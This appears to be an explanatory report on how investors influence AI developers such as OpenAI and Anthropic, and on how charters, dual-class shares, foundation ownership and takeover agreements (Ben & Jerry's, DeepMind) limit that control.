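# Limits on investor control of AI developers through company charters and statutes

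## How investors influence an AI developer, and what law and charters can change

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They raise much of it by selling shares. Investors who buy the shares usually get some say over the company through votes, board seats and vetoes. Investor control means the power to choose directors, or to compel or block company decisions, that someone has because they supplied money.

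Founders, lawyers and some legislators have tried to limit investor control of AI developers because they worry that investors seeking a return will press for unsafe or premature releases. Some limits are terms in a company's founding documents or in a linked trust, while others come from statutes or public officials. The limits aim to give a developer technical independence, meaning the freedom to decide what to train, test, release, delay or license, and on whose hardware, without an investor's permission. They may also worsen its capital access, meaning how much money it can raise, at what price and on what terms.

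### Shares, votes and directors

Startups typically organize as Delaware corporations, according to legal scholar Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. A share in such a corporation normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but Delaware law lets a company separate the two. Each share has one vote unless the company's founding document provides otherwise (Delaware Code, *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*), and a company may issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights (Delaware Code, *Stock and Dividends*).

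Under section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors runs the company. The board hires and fires the chief executive and decides when to issue new shares. Stockholders elect the board. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, even if they get less than half, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without cause. But if one class of shares has the right to elect a director, only that class can remove that director without cause. A class of shares with almost no financial value can therefore control one or most of the board's seats, and the investors cannot remove its directors without cause.

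*The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes two fiduciary duties that directors owe the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board has met both duties, courts apply the business judgment rule and do not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly.

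This gives directors considerable discretion. A board that delays a model for further testing can usually defend the delay as good for the company's long-term value, and Weiss thinks the fear of investor lawsuits over such choices is largely overstated. Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more discretion because they must also weigh a stated public benefit. Investors have more power through their votes than through lawsuits. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accordingly define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace whoever is in charge.

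### Which document holds the rule, and who can change it

A limit on investors is only as strong as the document that contains it.

| Document | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every corporation in the state | The legislature |
| Charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) | Share classes, their votes, and limits on the powers of directors or stockholders | The board proposes; a majority of the voting shares must approve, plus a majority of any class whose rights the change would harm |
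| Bylaws | Meetings, elections and other procedure | Stockholders, and also directors if the charter allows it |
| Stockholder agreement | Private promises among stockholders, or between them and the company | The parties to it |
| Trust agreement | Who votes the shares that a trust holds, and to what end | Whoever its terms name; for an ordinary voting trust, the parties in writing |

Bylaws rank below the charter, according to the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter. Stockholder agreements do too, though the law on them has changed. The investment bank Moelis had signed a contract that gave one stockholder a veto over all board decisions. A Delaware judge held the contract invalid because it conflicted with section 141's rule that directors manage the company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It*. The legislature responded with section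 122(18), now in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter. It lets a company agree not to take specified actions without a stockholder's consent, as long as the agreement does not contradict the charter.

Section 242 of the Delaware Code, in the subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, governs charter amendments. The board has to propose the amendment, so investors who hold a majority of votes must first replace the board if it is unwilling. Holders of nonvoting shares still get a class vote on any amendment that would worsen their shares' rights. If a charter requires a larger majority for some action than the statute does, repealing that requirement takes the same larger majority. A founder who wants a term to last will therefore attach a high voting threshold to it from the beginning.

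None of this binds the legislature. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 2026, revised section 242 with the agreement of two-thirds of the members of each house. It made a technical change to the rules for votes on the number of authorized shares, but the same procedure could produce a larger change.

### How a founder loses the majority

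Suppose a company has 10 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 6 million, and employees and early backers own the other 4 million. The company then sells new shares in three rounds: 1 million at $10, 2 million at $50 and 3 million at $200, for $710 million in all. The founder keeps all 6 million shares, but Delaware stockholders have no automatic right to buy into a new issue, so the founder's share of the votes falls from 60% to 37.5%.

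| After | Total shares | Founder's share of profits | Founder's votes if new shares vote | Founder's votes if new shares do not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 11 million | 54.5% | 54.5% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 13 million | 46.2% | 46.2% | 60% |
| Round 3 | 16 million | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

With ordinary shares, the founder loses their majority of the votes in the second round. After the third, the founder and the new investors each hold 37.5% of the votes, and employees and early backers hold the remaining 25%. If the holders of just over half of that 25% side with the investors, together they can remove the board. The founder's stake is worth $1.2 billion at the last price, but the founder no longer has a guaranteed say in who runs the company.

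Raising the same $710 million by selling non-voting shares leaves the founder with 60% of the votes and 37.5% of the profits. This assumes investors pay as much for a share without a vote as for one with a vote. If they insisted on a 10% discount, the same 6 million shares would raise $639 million, so keeping control would cost $71 million.

### The channels of influence

Voting is only one way an investor can influence a developer. In ordinary startup financing, as Weiss describes it, the lead investor in each large round gets a board seat. Founders control the board at first, then split it evenly with investors, often with a tie-breaking director acceptable to both sides. At a late stage, investors may hold most of the seats.

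Well before that point, investors usually have consent rights, which let them veto listed kinds of decisions, such as a new financing round. A veto can protect an investor against a founder's self-dealing or mistakes, but the investor can also use it for its own ends. Weiss gives the example of an investor who blocks a round on good terms in order to lead it instead. Smaller investors may get an observer seat, which lets them follow the board's work but not vote. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner, had one on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and reportedly gave it up in July 2024.

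Investors can influence a company by funding it in stages. Venture capital funds rarely give a startup all the money it will need at once. They fund one stage at a time, and their leverage grows as the cash runs down. The finance scholar William Sahlman, whom Weiss quotes, called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist." Outsiders assume that existing investors know the company best, so an existing investor's refusal to fund the next round can scare off other investors or make their money more expensive.

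A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often at the next funding round. Until it converts, the holder is a lender, and under section 221 of the Delaware Code, lenders can vote only if the charter allows it. The charter can also ensure that the note converts into shares with few or no votes. But the charter does not release the company from repaying the loan if the note never converts, or from keeping any other promises in the loan contract.

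Large technology companies can also gain influence by supplying computing power and training data as well as cash. By 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI. It also provided the computing power and held a license to OpenAI's technology, and critics saw this arrangement as close to control. Competition authorities have since examined partnership contracts of this kind. An exclusive supply contract can leave a developer unable to train its next model if the relationship breaks down. A license can let a partner use a finished model in its products on terms that the developer's board cannot later withdraw. OpenAI protected itself with a license term rather than a voting rule, excluding artificial general intelligence, its name for the highly capable systems it hoped to build, from everything it licensed to Microsoft.

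| Channel | Where the right sits | Can a change in voting rights reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Charter | Yes |
| Consent right | Charter or contract | In part: the charter can rule out a contractual veto, but removing votes alone leaves it in place |
| Observer seat | Usually a contract | No |
| Money released in stages | Investment contract, or mere practice | No |
| Convertible note | Loan contract | In part: it reaches votes after conversion, not repayment |
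| Exclusive computing supply | Supply contract | No |
| License to model technology | License contract | No |
| Refusing the next round | No document | No |

Company law offers one check on contracts with a powerful investor. When a controlling stockholder sells something to the company, section 144 of the Delaware Code protects the deal from challenge on fiduciary grounds only if a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders approved it, or if it was fair. But this rule applies to controlling stockholders, so it may not cover a cloud provider that owns a minority stake and gets its leverage from the developer's need for its chips.

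### Weiss's argument about informal control

Weiss concludes from these channels that formal control can fail even when the person who holds it has exactly the same interests as society. In a simple model of this, a startup has one product, worth V to society. Adding a safety feature would raise that value by 10 but slightly reduce profits. The startup depends on one investor, who threatens to withhold all further funding unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the startup closes, the value to society is zero.

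Without the threat, the ideal controller would build the feature and release the product whenever V + 10 is above zero. Under the threat, the controller must either release the product as it stands, worth V, or let the company close. The loss to society is therefore max(V + 10, 0) − max(V, 0). At V = −15 the threat changes nothing, since the product is harmful even with the feature. At V = −5 the controller lets the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. At V = 5 the controller gives in and releases the product without the feature, and society loses the 10 it would have added. This last result is uncomfortable because giving in is the right decision for a controller who cares only about the public. Weiss writes that only a "fundamentalist" about safety would hold out, and society would be worse off as a result.

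The model assumes a single investor with no rivals. That investor loses its whole stake if the company closes, so the threat may be a bluff. Sought-after AI companies are often in a better position. According to the law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), founders with strong leverage now obtain economic terms that a less competitive market would have denied them. A developer with five eager investors can ignore a threat from one of them, but it can't ignore a threat from its only possible supplier of computing power, so a competitive funding market seems to me little reassurance in that case.

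Weiss's best-known example is OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all employees then threatened to quit, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had backed the dismissal lost their seats. The episode shows that formal control can fail quickly. It is weaker evidence of investors' influence, because the staff's threat to quit might have been enough to bring Altman back without pressure from investors.

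### Four questions for every mechanism

Non-voting shares give the founder the power to override investors, but the founder may want profit as much as any investor does. Other arrangements give that power to a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can overrule them for the sake of a stated mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, for the reasons Weiss gives. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, since they answer to nobody, and may damage the mission along with the investment. Weiss also questions guardians' competence, because outsiders without a financial stake may understand the technology less well than the insiders they are supposed to restrain.

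A limit also needs someone who can enforce it. Stockholders can go to court when a company breaks its charter, but they have little incentive to enforce a rule meant to restrain them. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits but have no equivalent role in public benefit corporations. Weiss cites legal scholars who describe enforcement as often weak even for nonprofits.

Limits also differ in who can remove them: the board and a bare majority of votes, a protected class of shares, or the legislature. Some structures, including Anthropic's trust, have a supermajority override, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove a guardian or change its powers. Fried and Reiter call this override a "kill switch" and argue that it makes the guardians less dangerous to investors and less able to carry out their mission.

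Limits on investor control may also reduce how much money a developer can raise. Venture funds rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so a cap on profits threatens their business model in a way that a loss of votes does not. Weiss expects unusual structures to put off both investors and staff. The effect on fundraising is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same company would have raised on ordinary terms. The usable evidence is indirect and consists of the discount investors demand for shares with weaker rights and the changes in structure they require before investing.

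## Founder share classes and foundation owners before AI

Before training an AI model took billions of dollars, founders who wanted to raise money without giving investors control mostly used one of two arrangements. They kept shares with extra votes and sold shares with fewer, or they gave the controlling shares to a foundation that nobody owns. In both arrangements, investors can hold most of the economic stake and still be outvoted on every decision. A founder can use the controlling votes for any purpose, including profit, while a foundation has to follow its charter.

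### Ten votes a share

Founders of dual-class companies usually keep shares with ten votes each and sell one-vote shares to the public. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 ten-vote shares and the public holds 909 one-vote shares, so the founder has 910 votes against 909 and controls the company with 9.1% of its equity. More generally, a founder who holds all the high-vote shares, each with k votes, keeps a majority of the votes with any equity stake above 1/(k + 1).

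| Votes per founder share | Stake the founder must exceed to keep a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

High-vote shares often turn into ordinary shares when their holder sells them, so a founder who sells too many loses control. A founder can avoid this by selling non-voting shares instead. In 2016 Facebook adopted a plan to create such shares, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell two-thirds of his shares and keep his voting majority. The plan would have cut the equity he needed to control the company from about 12.8% to about 4.3%. Facebook shelved it in 2017, after a stockholder sued.

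Some companies give the controller a fixed share of the votes or board seats. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford however few shares it owns, and by early 2015 it owned 1.78% of the equity. At the New York Times Company, the controlling family elects 70% of the board with less than 11% of the equity. Anthropic's founders have a similar right through a single share with 50.1% of the vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

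Founders usually have to secure their extra votes before the company lists. Since 1994, US exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of shares but have not let listed companies reduce their existing stockholders' votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). A company that already has unequal votes can still add non-voting shares after listing, as Facebook planned to.

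### The case for extra votes

Supporters argue that extra votes protect long-term projects from impatient investors. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), whose model Adams and Ferreira summarize, consider a founder choosing between a project that shows results quickly and one that is worth more but looks disappointing at first. Under one share, one vote, poor early results may lead to a fight for control that the founder loses, so the founder may choose the less valuable project.

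Suppose, for illustration, that the founder owns 20% of the company and values staying in charge at 20. The quick project is worth 100, so it gives the founder 40, with 20 from the shares and 20 from the job. The long project is worth 140, but the founder may lose the job before it pays off, with probability p. Its expected value to the founder is 28 from the shares plus 20(1 − p) from the job, so the founder prefers the quick project if p is above 0.4. If the founder has enough votes to rule out dismissal, p is zero and the founder chooses the long project.

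An AI developer that holds back a model for another six months of testing similarly has less to show investors in the meantime, but a founder with a voting majority cannot lose control of the company over the delay. The same votes also protect a founder who wants to skip the testing, just as protection in Chemmanur and Jiao's model lets an untalented founder stop making an effort.

### Entrenchment and sunset clauses

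*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) examines how dual-class structures fare as a company ages. The founder who was the best person to run a company when it listed may not be twenty years later, and may have sold most of their shares by then. The paper's main example is the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone took control of Viacom in 1987 and secured that control with a dual-class structure in 1990. In 2016, when Redstone was 93, Viacom's former chief executive and a director brought a lawsuit alleging that he was profoundly ill, physically and mentally. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but had no say in who controlled the company.

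Founders have little reason to give up their extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a company, and equal voting would raise its value by $1 billion. The founder would gain $50 million. If control is worth $200 million to the founder, the founder will refuse, and the other stockholders will miss out on $950 million. The problem gets worse as the founder's stake shrinks, because the founder would get less of the increase in value.

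Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause, a charter term that ends the extra votes on a set date or after a set event. They suggest ending them ten or fifteen years after listing, unless stockholders unconnected to the founder vote for an extension. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large stockholders, asked US exchanges to require sunsets. R Street Institute's letter *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* opposes a rule of this kind, which it describes as a limit of seven years with one possible extension of up to seven more. The letter defends the absence of sunsets as a product of private bargaining. Sharfman (2019), in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*, also opposes requiring them.

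Many companies already have sunset clauses, but founders can often avoid triggering them. The charter of Zynga, a games company, ends the extra votes once the high-vote shares carry less than 10% of all votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that its founder could have cut his stake to 0.15% of the equity without reaching that threshold. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, but it would suit a safety mission badly because the danger that justified limiting investors might be greater when the extra votes ended than when the company went public.

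### Valuation, tenure and returns

The evidence on company value broadly fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018), a working paper later updated with data through 2019, compared 563 pairs of US dual-class and single-class companies, matched by industry, assets and profitability before listing. It measured value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted about six years and then became a discount.

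Only companies run by founders under 49 had the initial premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their equity had widened. One would expect both results if a founder's vision matters most early on and self-interest matters more later. But Cremers and colleagues warn that when a company is in high demand, investors may both pay a high price and let insiders keep extra votes. The premium would then fade along with the demand, even if the votes had no effect.

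Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015, according to Adams and Ferreira. Young dual-class companies traded at a roughly 9% premium, and their productivity and innovation later declined relative to single-class companies. When companies eliminated the extra votes, share prices rose 4.4% at mature companies but did not rise at young ones. Adams and Ferreira still judge the evidence on value inconclusive, because no study has cleanly separated the effect of the extra votes from the effect of other traits of the companies that adopt them.

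Extra votes also seem to protect chief executives' jobs less than critics suppose. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, matched each of 79 dual-class companies with two single-class ones. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Acquisitions explained the whole gap, since buyers took over 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. Resignations and dismissals by the board were about equally common in both groups. For an AI developer, protection from takeover matters in its own right, because a buyer could quickly change its safety policies.

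In 2025, 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public had more than one class of shares, up from 3 of 53 in 2014 (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Ritter also measures the three-year returns of investors who bought at the first day's closing price. He compares these with the returns of the whole market and, separately, with those of companies of similar size and ratio of book value to price.

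| Technology listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |

Outside technology, the gap nearly disappears. Dual-class companies trailed similar companies by 12.1 points, and single-class companies trailed theirs by 13.8. The technology figures also compare different periods. By Ritter's annual counts, 48% of the dual-class technology companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class group went public in 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble. Comparing each company with others over the same years only partly corrects for this difference in timing.

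High returns can also mean that raising money cost the companies more, because investors who demand a lower price for shares with weak votes earn more on them later. Anderson and colleagues (2023) estimate that outside stockholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those in ordinary companies without a controlling family. They interpret this as compensation for the risk that the family will use its control at outside stockholders' expense. If they are right, the family pays for its control through the lower price the company gets whenever it sells shares.

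Investors do buy shares in dual-class companies, however. In 2025 these companies made up close to 95% of the market value of newly listed technology companies. Founders' ability to insist on extra votes seems to depend on how badly they need money. Adams and Ferreira report that Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found founder control became more common among software and web companies after cloud computing reduced their need for capital around 2006. Venture-backed companies with more financing rounds tended to have less founder control. An AI developer needs far more money than those software companies did, so its founders can keep their extra votes only if investors are competing to invest.

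### Control by a foundation

Founders retire, sell or die, and their heirs may want something different from what the founder wanted. An industrial foundation is meant to solve that problem. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) describes it as a private institution with no owners or members, legally separate from the founder. The founder's gift of shares is irreversible. The foundation may earn profits but can give them away only to charity. Schroeder and Thomsen write in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that a board runs the foundation under the founder's charter and a public authority supervises it.

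A foundation can use the same share classes as a founder. If it owns a quarter of a company's shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own the rest with one vote each, the foundation has 77% of the votes. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, which both have public stockholders, among the large Danish companies that foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of Novo Nordisk's directors, and Fried and Reiter think this deters takeover bids and makes campaigns by activist hedge funds nearly impossible.

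A foundation controls the German engineering company Bosch. Fried and Reiter classify Bosch as a company without investors, along with the browser maker Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia. Bosch can give up profit without taking anything from outside stockholders. But it can't sell shares to outsiders, so it has to grow on its own earnings and loans. An AI developer that must spend billions before it earns a profit cannot finance itself that way.

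### The Danish evidence

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on these foundations. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues used Danish data and found that foundations were more stable than other owners. Foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

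Thomsen and colleagues explain this through the rate at which managers discount future income. At a discount rate d, a payment due in t years is worth 1/(1 + d)^t of its face value today. They cite evidence that US managers use rates about twice their companies' cost of capital. If that cost is 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth $46 now, but a manager who discounts at 16% values it at $23 and may reject a good long-term project. A foundation has no owners waiting for dividends and no heirs who might sell, so it should have less reason to discount so heavily.

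Low debt makes a company safer but leaves less money for expansion. Lenders seem to like foundation owners. In an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation (Carlsbergfondet), Thomsen counts creditors among those who gain from foundation ownership, citing the research behind *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (Buchanan and Kaya, 2024). He also writes that foundation-owned companies are competitive on profitability and valuation. Researchers have studied growth much less, although it matters more than survival to a company trying to keep up with rivals that can sell voting shares freely.

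It is hard to tell how much of the difference the foundations cause. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) reports that Danish industrial foundations live five times longer than other companies. But founders tend to donate established, profitable companies. If foundations received only companies that had already survived ten years, those companies would outlive the average company even if the foundations did nothing. Cautious founders may also be more likely both to avoid debt and to set up a foundation, and matching companies by size and industry does not remove that difference in temperament.

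Independent foundation-owned companies are also rare. Thomsen very roughly estimates that there are 4,300 worldwide, or about 0.002% of all companies. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project, which is a possible conflict of interest. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added the missing acknowledgment of this funding in *Corrigendum*. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence.

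### Would the model work for an AI developer?

A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the US chocolate maker, and uses its income from the company to support a school. Fried and Reiter argue that neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk should reassure investors in an AI developer, because the controlling bodies at both companies want much the same thing as investors. The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing to the school, and the directors they appoint must put stockholders first. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives are to fund research, hospital work and other good causes, which requires dividends. The other is to give the company a stable basis for its work, which Fried and Reiter think the foundation achieves simply by keeping control.

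The argument is strongest for everyday decisions about running the company and weaker for takeover bids, because stockholders may want to accept a high bid that a foundation would refuse for the sake of stability. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that trust control of Hershey has some costs for other investors. Some evidence also suggests that foundations pursue more than profit. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry between 2003 and 2020, and found that the foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social performance. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points on a combined environmental, social and governance score, with no loss of financial competitiveness. These companies may have given up some profit for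 their purpose, but they did not have to withhold their main product.

An AI developer might have to give up profit to prevent harm. Suppose a foundation owns 25% of a developer and has 77% of the votes, and delaying a model for a year would cost $4 billion in profit. The foundation would bear $1 billion of the loss and outside investors $3 billion. A foundation that exists to fund hospitals would oppose the delay unless it protected more than $4 billion in later profits, and investors would agree. A foundation that exists to prevent harm from AI would order the delay whenever it thought the harm avoided mattered more than its own $1 billion loss, and investors could not stop it.

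How often the two would disagree depends on who bears the harm from an unsafe release. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer more than $4 billion, even an investor who cares only about money should want the delay. Drug companies are closer to that situation, since regulators can keep an unsafe drug off the market and injured patients can sue. An AI developer may be able to keep the revenue from a risky model while strangers bear much of the harm. In an extreme case, the developer's mission might require it to shut down, whereas Schroeder and Thomsen list the company's survival among the typical goals of an industrial foundation.

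So Fried and Reiter's distinction holds in the cases that matter most for safety. An AI developer could reassure investors by giving its controlling foundation a purpose like the Hershey trust's, but the foundation would then have little more reason than the investors to refuse a profitable release.

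## Mission boards agreed in takeovers: Ben and Jerry's and DeepMind, 2000 to 2026

Founders who sell a whole company give up the votes that protected its mission, but they can still ask the buyer for commitments. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board that would look after goals other than profit. Google did the same when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Both buyers kept full ownership. Fried and Reiter now cite the Ben & Jerry's board as a warning to investors in AI developers.

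### What the Ben & Jerry's directors could decide

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and controlled it through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers appeared. Unilever's lawyers designed an unusual board to make its bid stand out, according to *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief by the company's former independent directors and its charity, the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation. The brief quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time on how long the board would last: "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock."

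Unilever became the only stockholder of Ben & Jerry's. Vermont law lets the stockholders of a close corporation, a type of company with few owners, restrict the board's powers by agreement. Fried and Reiter describe how the agreements divided control.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and trademark licenses | The chief executive, but a board majority could veto anything it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
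| Charitable giving | The board |
| Finance and operations | Unilever |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| Everything else | Unilever |

Ben and Jerry's board had eleven seats, and Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of the nine asked it to. Their role was to guard the company's mission, and no supermajority could override them. They could veto a product or a license, but they had no staff of their own to carry out a decision. Every employee reported, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive Unilever had picked.

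The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public fight. By the directors' account, they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that ruled out genetically modified ones. Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they did not sue until 2022.

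### The license dispute and the override

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever had objected. The announcement also said that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee who controlled the website, had added that sentence against the wishes of the board, which had authority over the social mission. The directors disowned the sentence in a separate statement to NBC News.

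The licensee sued, and several US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by transferring everything needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, including the Hebrew version of the brand name. Fortune (2022) reported that the Ben and Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting no. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed.

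The directors and Unilever settled in December 2022, and the licensee kept the business. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Overriding the board therefore cost Unilever about $25 million in promised payments over a decade. The company had been worth about $150 billion in 2021.

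Unilever refused to fund the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking Ben & Jerry's public statements on political issues. Unilever denied censoring anyone. It argues that the parent company has ultimate authority and that the social mission must stay nonpartisan, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

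### How the new parent replaced the directors

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. It kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which put Mittal and two others over the limit. The remaining independent directors left on January 1 after declining to certify Magnum's code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board*. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left and that the other two had links to the parent company.

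Magnum has also accused Mittal of misconduct, including the allegations reported in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

The merger agreement allowed the owner to remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked for it, and they had not. Magnum responds that it lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors no longer met the requirements for the job. The directors argue that Magnum's actions amounted to removal, and that most of those who lost their seats had served less than nine years.

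In August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. The ruling did not decide whether Unilever had wrongly silenced the board. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

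The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's itself to a court order if Unilever broke the terms. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and chose its chief executive, so on this reading the company needed Unilever's permission to sue it. The directors had argued that such a reading would make their rights illusory. Corporate lawyers now raise a similar concern, asking whether the structure was ever meant to last, according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026).

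Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

### DeepMind's weaker promise

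When DeepMind's founders sold their company, they also secured a promise from the buyer. Google beat Facebook to the deal and agreed to set up an ethics board, according to Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that as far as he knew Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. Tallinn did not take part in the negotiations, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School website. If he is right, the founders gave up some money for a say in how Google would use their technology.

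DeepMind got much weaker protections for its mission than Ben & Jerry's had. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors who guarded the mission held most of the board seats, with written powers and a rule against their removal. Published accounts of the DeepMind deal describe an ethics board, but no separate share class with its own votes and no outside trustee or public official who could enforce Google's promise. Google could therefore decide how much influence the ethics board had.

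Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, gives a newer account. A passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a DeepMind safety board meeting at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting and, according to the book, then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. The account may lean toward Hassabis's view, since Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. It still suggests a practical problem with outside guardians, which is that the people who know enough to oversee an AI developer may also want to fund or found a competitor.

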